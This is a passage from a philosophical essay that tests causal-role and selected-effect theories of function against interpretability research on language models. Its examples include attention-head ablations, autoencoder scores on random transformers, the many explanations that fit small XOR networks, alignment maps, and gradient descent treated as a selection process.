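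This doesn't make the first label false, because Cummins defines a function relative to a particular analysis. But the broader analysis explains why the head behaves as it does on the narrow task, while we could not have used the narrow one to predict what the head would do with "All's fair in love and". That is a reason to prefer the broader label, even if both describe real roles.

### The same problem in brain circuits

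Neuroscientists also intervene on parts of circuits to learn what those parts do. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, examines how they use the results to assign functions. Her main example is the mouse dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus.

In one set of experiments, researchers marked the cells in this region that were active while a mouse explored a new place. They later activated those cells while giving the mouse foot shocks somewhere else. When the mouse returned to the first place, it froze in fear, although nothing bad had ever happened there. The researchers concluded that the cells store memories. According to Mace, they relied on earlier research that had located memories in this region. She counts at least six functions that would fit the results. For example, the cells might store the memory, or they might only index a memory stored in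 the cortex.

Mace prefers what she calls subtractive analysis, in which researchers try to rule out some candidate functions. They can test rival functions against one another, vary the task while studying the same part, or compare different parts. Brian Bernier and colleagues varied the task in a 2017 study. When they inhibited the dentate gyrus, mice still seemed able to recall where they had received shocks. The researchers then introduced a similar but harmless place and let some of the mice explore it beforehand. With the dentate gyrus inhibited, the mice appeared to confuse the two places. This suggested that the region helps mice tell similar places apart, which the simpler experiment could not have shown.

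One difficulty Mace identifies is much less serious for neural networks. Neuroscientists cannot hold the rest of a circuit fixed while they change one part, but path patching lets researchers come close to this in a network. Her other difficulty remains. Researchers cannot observe a function directly, so they have to choose among the candidates they have thought of, and their experiments may not distinguish between them. The test sentences in the 2022 study were all about names, so they could not distinguish a head that suppresses names from one that suppresses any copied word. McDougall and colleagues could tell the difference because they changed the text, which is a subtractive analysis in Mace's sense.

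Mace suspects that researchers often fail to tell functions apart because their standard experiments are too simple, and she recommends varying them. Researchers tend to return to a familiar task instead, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives a good reason to do so, since new findings can then be compared with earlier work on the same circuit. But a role that researchers confirm repeatedly on one type of sentence may still be a special case of a broader role.

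### Do researchers claim more than a role?

Mace writes that "functions are more than causal roles" and that anyone interested in functions has to address what a part is for. She still follows the causal-role tradition in deriving this purpose from the part's place in a larger system, which in neuroscience is usually the whole animal. She also counts a failure to perform the role as a dysfunction, which Cummins was unwilling to do.

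Researchers go beyond describing a component's role most clearly when they suggest why it exists. Wang and colleagues remark in a footnote that gradient descent is unlikely to "select for" perfectly redundant parts. Trott sees a clear link between what induction heads do and the training objective of language models, because keeping track of earlier sequences is an intuitive way to predict the next token. He makes a similar point about heads that attend to the preceding token. In nine training runs for each of four model sizes, strong attention to the preceding token tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps. This regular timing fits the idea that training favours such heads because they are useful, but Trott measured where the heads attend and did not test whether training strengthened them because of their effects on the loss.

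McDougall and colleagues distinguish more carefully between what a component does and why it formed. They found that removing L10H7's direct effect turned the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident. They don't conclude that the head is for keeping confidence in check, because this effect could be incidental to why the head formed. Training might instead have produced it to counteract crude copying by earlier components, or for some other reason, and they left the question to later research.

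McDougall and colleagues also warned that the reason a head forms may differ from the main way it reduces the loss once training is over. L10H7 often suppresses not only a word but also its close relatives, such as "prison" after "prisons". They thought this behavior might have emerged only after the head had formed. If so, suppressing related words is part of the head's role in the finished model, but it cannot explain why the head formed.

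## The liberality objection applied to neural networks

The liberality objection, that Cummins's account counts too many things as having functions, may be harder to answer for neural networks than for organisms. In biology, defenders can reply that only products of selection are complicated enough to be worth analysing, but a neural network is complicated even before training, when its weights are random.

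The liberality objection has three versions. Researchers might count too many of a part's effects as functions, find functions in networks that have learned nothing, or find several conflicting analyses that fit the same network equally well.

### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the processor of an early Atari games console, which engineers already understand. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used this work to simulate the chip and run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it. They then removed one transistor at a time from the simulation and checked whether each game would still start.

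Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 transistors whose removal stopped one or two games. Removing some of these stopped only one game, so a researcher might conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors.

Jonas and Kording called this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and none is specialised for a game. They also thought the pattern was unlikely to hold for other games.

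Cummins's definition gives such a transistor a role in starting Donkey Kong. But a good explanation of how the game starts would describe how the transistor switches a current, how several transistors form a logic gate, and how several gates form an adder. "Enabling Donkey Kong" isn't a step in this explanation. It assigns the capacity we wanted to explain to a single part. Cummins's criteria for a good analysis count heavily against the label, because the part's supposed ability is neither simpler than the capacity nor different in kind from it.

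The marks are most useful when we have a better analysis to compare with the label. Engineers had one for this chip, but nobody has one for most of a language model. If ablating an attention head ruins one task and spares two others, the head may be for that task, or it may do something general that the other two don't need. Jonas and Kording suggested that they would have learned more from their lesions if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. Researchers can choose a language model's inputs freely, and some relabelled head L10H7 in GPT-2 small after studying it on a wider range of text.

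### Activity in the genome

Geneticists had already argued about a similar problem. In 2012 the ENCODE project, an effort to catalogue the working parts of human DNA, reported that about 80 per cent of the genome is functional. The project counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it showed certain biochemical activity, for example if proteins attached to it or cells copied it into RNA.

The biologists Dan Graur and W. Ford Doolittle both used the selected-effect account to criticise this claim. They argued that biochemical activity doesn't show that a stretch of DNA has a function in the sense that matters for deciding whether it is useful or junk, because a function in that sense requires an effect that selection has favoured.

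The causal-role account doesn't support the 80 per cent figure either. If a protein attaches to some DNA and nothing further happens in the cell, the attachment doesn't help explain anything the cell can do. Cummins's definition therefore excludes activity that has no relevant consequences. It still counts activity that contributes to some capacity by accident, which Graur and Doolittle's stricter standard excludes.

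In a neural network, a neuron that activates on a certain kind of text is like a stretch of DNA that a protein binds to. In both cases, we know that something happens but not whether it matters.

### Labels for untrained networks

Researchers often describe the parts of language models from their activity alone, and have automated this work. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to reconstruct the activations of one layer from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit is a candidate feature. A language model then reads passages on which the unit was active and writes a short description of what they have in common. To score the description, a language model uses it to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages are ones on which the unit was active. The description scores highly if these judgments are correct.

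Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether high scores depend on the model having learned anything. They used the Pythia models, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- the model as it was before training
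- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, scaled to match the originals
- the same, except that the model kept its trained token vectors

As a control, they also ran the trained model with a fresh random vector for every token, so a word had a different vector each time it occurred.

For each autoencoder, they scored 100 units. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Trained and random versions differed more in small models, where the random versions scored relatively poorly. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had earlier also distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues had found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. So in many settings, though not in all, the scores don't distinguish trained models from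 random ones.

A random network can produce units that are easy to describe because it still responds to the same word consistently. In one random version of the largest model, one unit was active on the word "small" and another on "tasks". The control removed this consistency, and its scores fell sharply. Trained models also had units for single words, but in later layers their units tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, which did not happen in the random versions. Heap and colleagues detected this difference by calculating how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens, which the usual score doesn't measure.

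These results are a bigger problem for the scoring method than for Cummins. The score measures when a unit is active, not what it contributes. A random network predicts text very badly, so it has no predictive skill for its units to help explain. The units might have a role in keeping different words apart, but that is a modest capacity that a random network has without learning anything.

Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run their measures on random networks as a baseline. If a random network scores as well as the trained one, the score is no evidence that training gave the part a role. A higher score for the trained network shows that training changed the part, but researchers still have to find out what the part contributes.

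### Many analyses of one small network

Interventions give better evidence about what a part contributes, but several analyses may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list all or nearly all of the possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

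They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one tiny network.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry out its steps. There are at least two natural ways to compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. They found 159 ways of matching these two algorithms to the network. Each match passed a strict test in which they changed the value of a step and checked that the output changed as it would in the algorithm.

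Suppose that a neuron adds its two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we treat everything above 0.5 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate. If we put the cutoff at 1.5, it is an AND gate. Both readings fit the neuron's activity, yet they give it different functions. The description "adds the inputs" is better than either, and the conflict arises because we forced three values into two. Some of the many readings may arise in a similar way, but Méloux and colleagues did not set out to measure how many.

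Several circuits for the same task are less troubling than several readings of the same neurons. Two circuits that can each compute XOR may both contribute to what the whole network does, just as both kidneys remove waste although one would be enough. The 85 circuits passed only a test of whether each could do the task alone, and Wang and colleagues' completeness test might reject some of them.

The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. But networks that learned several logical operations at once had fewer explanations per operation, at least up to four operations. Language models do many things at once, which gives some reason to hope that they also have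 fewer explanations for each.

The problem persisted in a larger network. Méloux and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments either.

Cummins's point that different explanations can serve different interests doesn't answer the objection here, because Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour and the standards for a good explanation in advance. They suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation. But anyone who says that a certain neuron is an OR gate is claiming more than that the explanation is useful for prediction or control.

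### Matching any algorithm to any network

In the XOR study, researchers matched the steps of an algorithm to groups of neurons. In larger networks, the information for one step is often spread over many neurons, so researchers look for it with an alignment map, a reversible rule that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers of the same length. Some of these numbers stand for a variable in the algorithm.

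Take the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink. A simple algorithm for completing it has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. If the giver is the first person, the algorithm answers with the second name, and vice versa. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers:

- run the network on the sentence and apply the map to one layer's activations
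- replace the numbers that stand for the variable with those from a sentence in which the other person is the giver
- run the map backwards, put the resulting activations into the network and let it finish
- check whether the network now gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same change

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct answers over many sentences. If it is close to 100 per cent, researchers usually conclude that the network carries out the algorithm.

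This conclusion depends on which maps we allow, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their theorem concerns any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- For each layer and each possible answer, some activations in that layer would make the network give that answer.
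- The network is big enough to fit the algorithm, with its steps in the right order and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

Under these assumptions, there is always an alignment map that makes the network match the algorithm perfectly. The match holds for every replacement that uses values from actual inputs, including several replacements at once. So if two very different algorithms solve the same task, a network that solves it and has room for both will match both.

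In the proof, every input produces its own activations, so the map can give each input a unique code and write the whole code into every number on the list. Any one of these numbers is then enough to work out the value of the variable it stands for. When researchers replace some of the numbers, they create a mixture of codes that never occurs in normal use. The map can send each mixture to activations that happen to make the network give the right answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map is in effect an enormous lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

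Such a map might exist without anyone being able to find it, so they also trained maps on Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The more powerful maps, which were themselves neural networks, matched the algorithm about John and Mary almost perfectly to models with random weights. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task, which the random models could not do. The result is therefore even more worrying for anyone who treats high accuracy as proof that the network uses the algorithm.

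### Which maps should count?

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. A linear map can rotate the space of activations but not bend it, so a variable has to lie along fixed directions. In the model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect match only late in training, at roughly the same time as the model itself became able to do the task. The restriction restored the difference between a trained and an untrained network, at least in this case. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

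A restriction to linear maps also needs a justification, since a network might store some information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that some networks do. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that small networks have done so, but they knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a variable of an algorithm non-linearly. Even if they are right, the restriction wouldn't settle the XOR cases, because Méloux and colleagues matched variables to neurons directly.

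Geiger and colleagues use a small example to show why some matches seem wrong. The task is to say whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. The natural algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair and compares the results. A different device could have one part that checks the first pair and another that works out the final answer directly from all four objects. No part of this device checks the second pair. But we can recover that result by comparing the outputs of the two parts, because the final answer agrees with the check on the first pair exactly when the second pair matches. Under a suitable map, the device therefore counts as running the natural algorithm.

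On Cummins's definition, we should ask whether the analysis explains how the device gets its answer. In this device, the part that checks the first pair doesn't affect the answer, and ablating it would change nothing. An analysis that gives this part a role in producing the answer is mistaken. The definition excludes this mistake as long as we apply it to the device's own parts, but we can reintroduce the mistake if we let a map define new parts.

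Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm if a map between them, even an elaborate one, lets us change the network's answers in a predictable way. Such a map gives us some control over the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also let us predict what the network will do in new cases. A child who uses the natural algorithm to solve the task with shapes and faces should also be able to solve it with arrows, provided she can tell up from down.

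Lookup tables fail this test. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. Testing on new cases is therefore a better safeguard than banning non-linear maps, because it still lets researchers discover a non-linear variable that the network really uses. Such testing is less helpful for XOR, which has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so an analysis that gets all four right has few new cases on which it could fail.

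How much this matters depends on what we want from the explanation, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge. A complicated map may be enough for controlling a single, fixed behaviour, but predicting how a model will handle unfamiliar text requires an analysis that carries over to such text. Once we have decided what we want from the explanation, a function claim can still turn out to be false.

Geiger and colleagues add that to predict how a system will adapt to new tasks, we also need to know how it learns, which Cummins's definition leaves out.

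## Selected-effect functions: Wright, Millikan and Neander

Selected-effect theorists define a part's function by the history that Cummins left out. This lets them explain how pumping can help explain why a heart exists, even though the heart begins to form before it has any blood to pump. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, uses the example of a zebra's stripes, which deter biting flies. Stripes kept flies off earlier zebras, the striped animals left more offspring than others, and today's zebras inherited the stripes.

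The French philosopher Edmond Goblot defended a selected-effects theory of function in the early twentieth century, counting both natural selection and intelligent design as kinds of selection (Garson 2020, *Edmond Goblot’s (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*). The modern debate began with Larry Wright's 1973 article "Functions". Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, regards much of the work that followed as a refinement of Wright's idea, although several of the later writers denied this.

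### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if and only if

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and hearts pump blood as a consequence of being there, so pumping is their function. The thumping sound is also a consequence of hearts being there, but it isn't why animals have them, so it isn't their function.

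The second condition rules out a different mistake. Oxygen is in the bloodstream because it combines with haemoglobin, the protein that carries it, but Wright thought it absurd to conclude that combining with haemoglobin is the oxygen's function. Combining is how the oxygen gets into the blood, not a consequence of its being there. Wright took the oxygen's function to be releasing energy from food, which is a consequence of its being there.

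The formula doesn't mention natural selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Wright wanted it to cover artefacts as well as organs, and to suit creationist biologists as well as evolutionary ones. For the same reason he intended "does" to have no tense, so X might be there because it did Z, does Z now or will do Z.

In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse showed that Wright's formula was too broad. In his example, a scientist builds a laser and connects it by a rubber hose to a supply of chlorine gas. He notices a break in the hose, but before he can mend it he breathes in the escaping gas and falls unconscious. The break is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have repaired it. The release of gas is also a consequence of the break, so both of Wright's conditions hold, yet nobody would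 say that the break is for releasing gas.

Wright later conceded a similar counterexample. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go, the formula implies that the function of his grip is to let electricity run through him. Wright responded by requiring the consequence to be a "virtue", which for natural selection means that it is adaptive.

Most later authors instead required a selection process. There have been many hearts, some pumped better than others, and these differences affected which kinds of heart later animals had. The break in the hose had no predecessors and no competitors. Requiring selection therefore excludes the hose, and we don't have to ask whether the escaping gas is good for anyone. But these authors have to say what counts as selection, which is especially difficult for parts that result from learning.

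### Millikan's proper functions

Ruth Millikan introduced her technical term "proper function" in a 1984 book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. The full definition takes up two chapters. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough version, on which an item A has the proper function F only if one of two conditions holds:

- A is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy, and it exists because those items did F, thanks in part to the properties that A has copied from them.
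- A is the product of an earlier device that had F as its own proper function and that normally achieves F by producing things like A.

Words are a simple example of the first condition. Speakers copy the word "green" from other speakers, and they keep doing so because the word has helped people communicate about green things. Millikan calls a group of items linked by copying a reproductively established family. Hearts are less simple, because no heart is a copy of another. Organisms copy genes, and the genes help build hearts, so Millikan puts hearts in a "higher-order" family, whose members are produced by items that are copies of one another.

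The second condition covers things with no predecessors of their own. A chameleon's skin, for example, might contain a mechanism for matching the colour of whatever the animal is sitting on. On a kind of surface no chameleon has met before, the mechanism would produce a pattern that has never existed. Selection cannot have favoured that pattern, but its function is still to hide the chameleon on that surface, and it gets this function from the mechanism. Millikan calls this a derived proper function. A can opener that works on a new principle also has one, derived from its inventor's purpose.

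Derived functions matter for neural networks because gradient descent does not build an attention head by copying earlier heads. If the training procedure has the function of producing accurate predictions, and normally does this by producing heads that copy text, an induction head might have a derived function even though it has no ancestors.

Millikan also needed to say under what conditions an item performs its function. A mouse tends to run away from cats, but not under water or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. It's tempting to say that the mouse runs away "under normal conditions", but Millikan argued that nobody can explain this phrase without referring to history. She considered several attempts:

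- Normal conditions might be those in which the mouse operates properly. This is circular, because operating properly is what we are trying to explain.
- They might be the average conditions for mice. But if someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, the remaining mouse's main disposition under "normal" conditions would be to explode.
- They might be the best conditions for the mouse to survive and multiply. But these would include a world without cats.

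For Millikan, normal conditions are roughly those mice were in when their dispositions helped them survive. In her 1984 book she capitalized "Normal" to distinguish this sense from "average". An item can fail to perform its function most of the time, as a mating display may. If the account applies to induction heads, their Normal conditions are those in which copying lowered the loss during training, such as text that repeats names and phrases. These may not be the conditions users most often create.

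Millikan insisted that her theory does not overlap with Wright's at all. Wright denied that "X is there because it does Z" means "X is there because things like X did Z in the past". Millikan objected that he never explained how a fact about what hearts do now could cause hearts to be there now. In her theory, "because" refers to ordinary past causes.

### Neander and the biologists' concept

Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, gave a narrower definition, which applies only to the parts of organisms. On this definition, a part's function is to do whatever parts of its type did that

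- contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, and
- caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces the part.

Inclusive fitness measures an organism's reproductive success, including its effects on the reproduction of its relatives. The relevant effect of a person's heart is pumping blood. A neural network has no genotype, so Neander's definition, as it stands, cannot apply to its components.

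Millikan and Neander also had different aims. Millikan offered a theoretical definition of function. Such a definition, like "water is H₂O", describes what a kind of thing really is, whether or not people have this in mind when they use the word. She rejected conceptual analysis as a confused programme. Conceptual analysis tries to find the conditions under which people apply a term. Neander defended it and tried to analyse the concept that biologists use when they assign functions to parts.

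Different evidence would count against Millikan's and Neander's accounts. Millikan contrasted functions with jade, which turned out to be two chemically distinct minerals. She claimed that organs, words, customs and tools all have functions for the same underlying reason. We could challenge her by showing that their functions have nothing important in common. We could challenge Neander by showing that biologists don't use "function" the way she says they do. Anyone who extended Neander's account to neural networks would also have to examine how interpretability researchers use the word, but extending Millikan's would not require this.

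Millikan did not regard Cummins as a direct competitor. She thought he had given a good account of functioning *as* something, as a rock can function as a paperweight. Her own definition is about what a thing's function *is*, and she didn't think a rock acquires a purpose whenever it happens to hold down paper.

### Recent selection

A part may persist long after it has stopped doing what selection first favoured it for. Natural selection shaped the forelimbs of the ancestors of penguins and emus for flight, but penguins use theirs to swim and emus have only small, vestigial wings. If any past selection were enough to give a part its function, the wings of both birds would still have the function of flight.

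To avoid this result, Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed "modern history" versions of the account in the 1990s, in which only recent selection determines a part's function. An emu's wing then no longer has the function of flight. If selection has recently maintained insect wings because they enable flight, flight is their function now, even if they first served to warm the body, as Kingsolver and Koehl suggested.

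Selection can continue even when every member of a species has a part, because harmful mutations keep arising and selection keeps removing them. Peter Schwartz suggested that a part should keep its function through periods without such variation, as long as it remains useful. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, showed that philosophers had been confusing two theories that differ on this point. On the strong theory, a part has a function only if selection favoured it for some effect. On the weak theory, it's enough that the effect helped the organism's ancestors reproduce and so pass the part on, even if the part never had rival versions.

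The choice between the weak and strong theories affects what evidence researchers would need from a training history to attribute a function to an attention head. On the weak theory, they might need evidence only that the head's effect helped keep it in the network. On the strong theory, they would also need evidence that training favoured the head over some alternative.

Modern-history theorists also need a way to decide which history belongs to a part. Bence Nanay objected that the selected-effect account is circular, because we need to know a part's type to find its function, but we often classify parts by function. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg replied that we can begin with the lineage, the chain of ancestors and descendants connected by inheritance, and divide it where selection for a given effect started or stopped. We can do this without first knowing the part's function. An emu's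 wing belongs to the same lineage as the wings of its flying ancestors, but to a later segment without selection for flight.

### Selection within a lifetime

People have been reading for only a few thousand years, too short a time for natural selection to have built a part of the brain for it. Yet neuroscientists say that some brain structures have functions in reading. Selected-effect theorists can account for these functions only if something other than evolution can confer them.

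Garson's generalised account defines a part's function as whatever the part did in the past that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. Differential retention means that some items persist while others disappear, so even parts that don't make copies of themselves can have functions. Garson's main case is competition between synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to other cells. Early in life, a single muscle fibre receives connections from several neurons, and these compete until only one is left. If the surviving synapse won because it was better at making the muscle fibre contract, then its function is to make the fibre contract.

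This account still excludes the break in Boorse's hose, which persisted because of something it did but had no rivals. A pile of rocks on a beach is harder to exclude. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, so there is differential retention, but we don't want to say that the rocks' hardness is for resisting the waves. Garson deals with such cases by requiring that members of a population affect one another's chances of persisting, as competing synapses do and rocks generally don't. To apply the account to a neural network, researchers would need to identify a population of components or weights that compete in this way during training.

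In the 1980s Fred Dretske described another way that parts could acquire functions through learning. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a bar after hearing a tone. Some state in its brain already occurs when the tone sounds, but at first this state doesn't affect what the rat's paws do. As the rat learns, the state begins to cause bar-pressing because it indicates the tone. Dretske held that conditioning (learning from rewards) has then recruited the state, giving it the function of indicating the tone.

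Dretske's account requires that learning gave the state control over behaviour because of what it indicated, but it does not require a population of rival states. This looks more like training strengthening a connection in a neural network. However, the rat's state already indicated the tone before learning began, whereas training a network often creates the response to the input and its effect on the output at the same time.

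Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* covers evolution and learning with one account of function. On his account, an outcome is a stabilised function of a system if the system produces it now because the consequences of producing it in the past helped to stabilise this behaviour. The stabilising process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or contributing to the survival of the individual organism. For example, when an infant learns to reach for toys, successful attempts strengthen the tendency to reach in the same way again, so getting hold of toys becomes a stabilised function. Shea also looks for robustness, which here means that the infant can reach a toy from many starting positions.

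On Shea's account, stabilised functions are outcomes that the whole system achieves. To explain what a particular group of neurons contributes to an infant's reaching, we still have to analyse how the infant reaches. This leaves room for analysis in Cummins's style, but history determines which achievement we should explain. For a language model, we would first identify the outcomes that feedback stabilised during training, then ask what each attention head contributes to them.

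### A duplicate with no history

Critics have long objected that something could have functions without any history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. His body disintegrates, and by coincidence the tree's molecules form an exact physical copy of him. Swampman, as Davidson called the copy, walks home and behaves just as Davidson would have. Swampman's heart pumps blood, but on a selected-effect account it has no function, because no earlier hearts explain why it is there. Boorse had earlier used the example of a species of lions that came into existence by accident.

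Millikan accepted this consequence in her own example of a similar accidental double. She compared the double's heart to fool's gold, which looks enough like gold to mislead people who fully understand the word "gold". The double's heart has the usual marks of purpose, but those marks don't make something purposive, just as turning litmus paper red doesn't make a liquid acidic. She added that nothing in the double could be defective, since none of its parts is supposed to do anything.

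This reply depends on Millikan's view that her definition is theoretical, so a fictional case cannot refute it. Neander disagreed with her about conceptual analysis, so she could not use the reply as it stands. But if the concept is the one biologists use, what most people would say about Swampman is weak evidence, and biologists have never needed to describe an animal without ancestors.

Accounts that include learning weaken the objection slightly. Once Swampman begins to learn, some of his neural connections can acquire functions, though his heart still has none.

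A network whose random starting weights happened to form a working induction head would be a closer analogue of Swampman than a copy of a trained network, whose weights come from the original. Before any training, the head would contribute to the network's ability to repeat text, so it would have a causal-role function but no selected-effect function. If training then preserved the head because repeating text lowered the loss, the head might acquire a selected-effect function on an account that counts retention as selection, even though its weights might hardly have changed.

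### Finding functions without knowing the history

William Harvey worked out that the heart circulates the blood in the early seventeenth century, more than two hundred years before Darwin published his theory of natural selection, so he cannot have meant that selection had favoured hearts for circulating blood. Wright, Boorse and others used his case to argue against definitions of function that mention natural selection.

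Millikan replied that this objection applies only to an analysis of what people mean. People could identify water long before they knew any chemistry, and Harvey could identify the heart's function without knowing what made it the function. Neander's approach leads to a different answer. If she is analysing the concept that biologists use now, it doesn't matter whether Harvey had the same one.

Present-day anatomists are a more serious problem, particularly for Neander, because they know about natural selection and still assign functions without evidence of selection. Amundson and Lauder agreed with her that an account of function should fit how biologists use the concept, and they defended causal-role functions by that standard.

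In her 2017 paper on functional analysis, Neander accepted that selected functions have no relevant causal power in the working body. A heart's history of selection for pumping, for example, does not itself move blood. But she argued that selected functions can help physiologists explain how complex systems operate. A physiology textbook describes how a normal heart works, although many hearts are diseased or damaged, and a selected function could provide the standard for what counts as normal. This argument supports using both accounts in physiology, but it doesn't show that physiologists need evidence of selection whenever they describe what a part does.

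Biologists can often infer a part's selected function from what it does now, because an organ as complicated as the heart is unlikely to have arisen without selection for something it does. The inference can go wrong, since a part may have become useful for a new purpose only recently. Interpretability researchers take the same risk if they infer from an ablation why an attention head is there. Their inference works only if training tends to produce heads because of effects that the heads still have when training ends.

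## Whether gradient descent is a selection process

Selected-effect theorists disagree about what counts as selection, and some of their definitions fit gradient descent much better than others. Gradient descent seems like selection in that it changes a network's weights in ways that tend to lower the loss. To apply the definitions, we need to know what determines how training changes a weight.

### How training assigns credit

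In symbols, the basic update rule is

θ ← θ − η∇L

where θ (theta) is the list of all the weights, η (eta) is the step size, L is the loss and ∇L is the list of slopes, one for each weight. Mathematicians call these slopes partial derivatives.

For a small step, the change in the loss is approximately the sum of each weight's slope times its movement:

change in L ≈ g₁Δθ₁ + g₂Δθ₂ + …

Here g₁ is the slope for the first weight and Δθ₁ is how far that weight moves. The update rule makes every movement equal to −η times the slope, so

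change in L ≈ −η(g₁² + g₂² + …)

In a small gradient descent step, the change to each weight lowers the loss by about the step size times the square of that weight's slope. Squares are never negative, so to this approximation no weight's change raises the loss. If two weights have slopes of 3 and −1 and the step size is 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.01 × (9 + 1) = 0.1, and the change to the first weight accounts for 90 per cent of the fall.

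This formula gives credit to changes in weights, not to what a component does. The link between them is in how the slopes arise. If a neuron has activation *a*, and a weight *w* connects it to a later neuron whose incoming sum is *z*, then

slope for *w* = *a* × slope for *z*

When the neuron is inactive on an example, *a* is zero and that example doesn't change *w*. When the neuron is active and a higher *z* would have lowered the loss, *w* rises. Training therefore strengthens a neuron's influence because the neuron was active on examples where more influence would have lowered the loss.

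However, if *w* starts at zero, the neuron has no effect through this connection, but training still increases *w* if an effect would help. The first update therefore depends on an effect the neuron could have but has never had, and only later updates depend on one it already has.

### Weights that help and weights that hurt

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, measured how far real training departs from the ideal in which every weight helps. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, multiplies each weight's movement at every step by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. A weight helps at that step if the product is negative and hurts if it is positive. Training used small batches of data, as usual, but the researchers calculated these slopes on the whole training set.

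In tests of four small image networks, two on handwritten digits and two on small colour photographs, only 50.2 to 57.8 per cent of the weights that had any effect at a step helped, averaged over training. No small group of weights did most of the helping, since a typical weight hurt at almost half of the steps.

Lan and colleagues gave several reasons why a weight might move the wrong way. A small batch may be unrepresentative, so the slope computed from it can have the wrong sign. Many training procedures use momentum, which carries part of the earlier movements into the next step. A step may also be so long that the slope changes along the way. In one of the photograph networks, a ResNet, weights reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average.

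Training may still be selective. Many animals with a useful trait die young, and selection still favours the trait if it helps on balance. Similarly, we would add up a weight's credit over the whole of training. But in an experiment with ten runs of the ResNet, the first and last layers hurt even on balance. Lan and colleagues suspected that these layers were lagging slightly behind the others. When they froze the last layer at its random starting weights, the network reached a lower training loss.

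That frozen layer has a causal role in everything the network does, because it produces the output. But training never changed its weights, so their effects don't explain their values. The other layers adapted to them. In one of the digit networks, about 20 per cent of the weights had no effect on the loss, mostly because they were connected to pixels that are blank in every image. These weights lasted through training because nothing changed them.

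Retention depends more clearly on effects when the training procedure includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. (Lan and colleagues trained without it.) The rule becomes

θ ← θ − η(∇L + λθ)

where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the decay. A weight that never affects the loss now shrinks towards zero. A useful weight can settle at the value where the slope of the loss balances the decay. This resembles the way natural selection maintains an organ by removing harmful mutations as they arise.

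### Directed change

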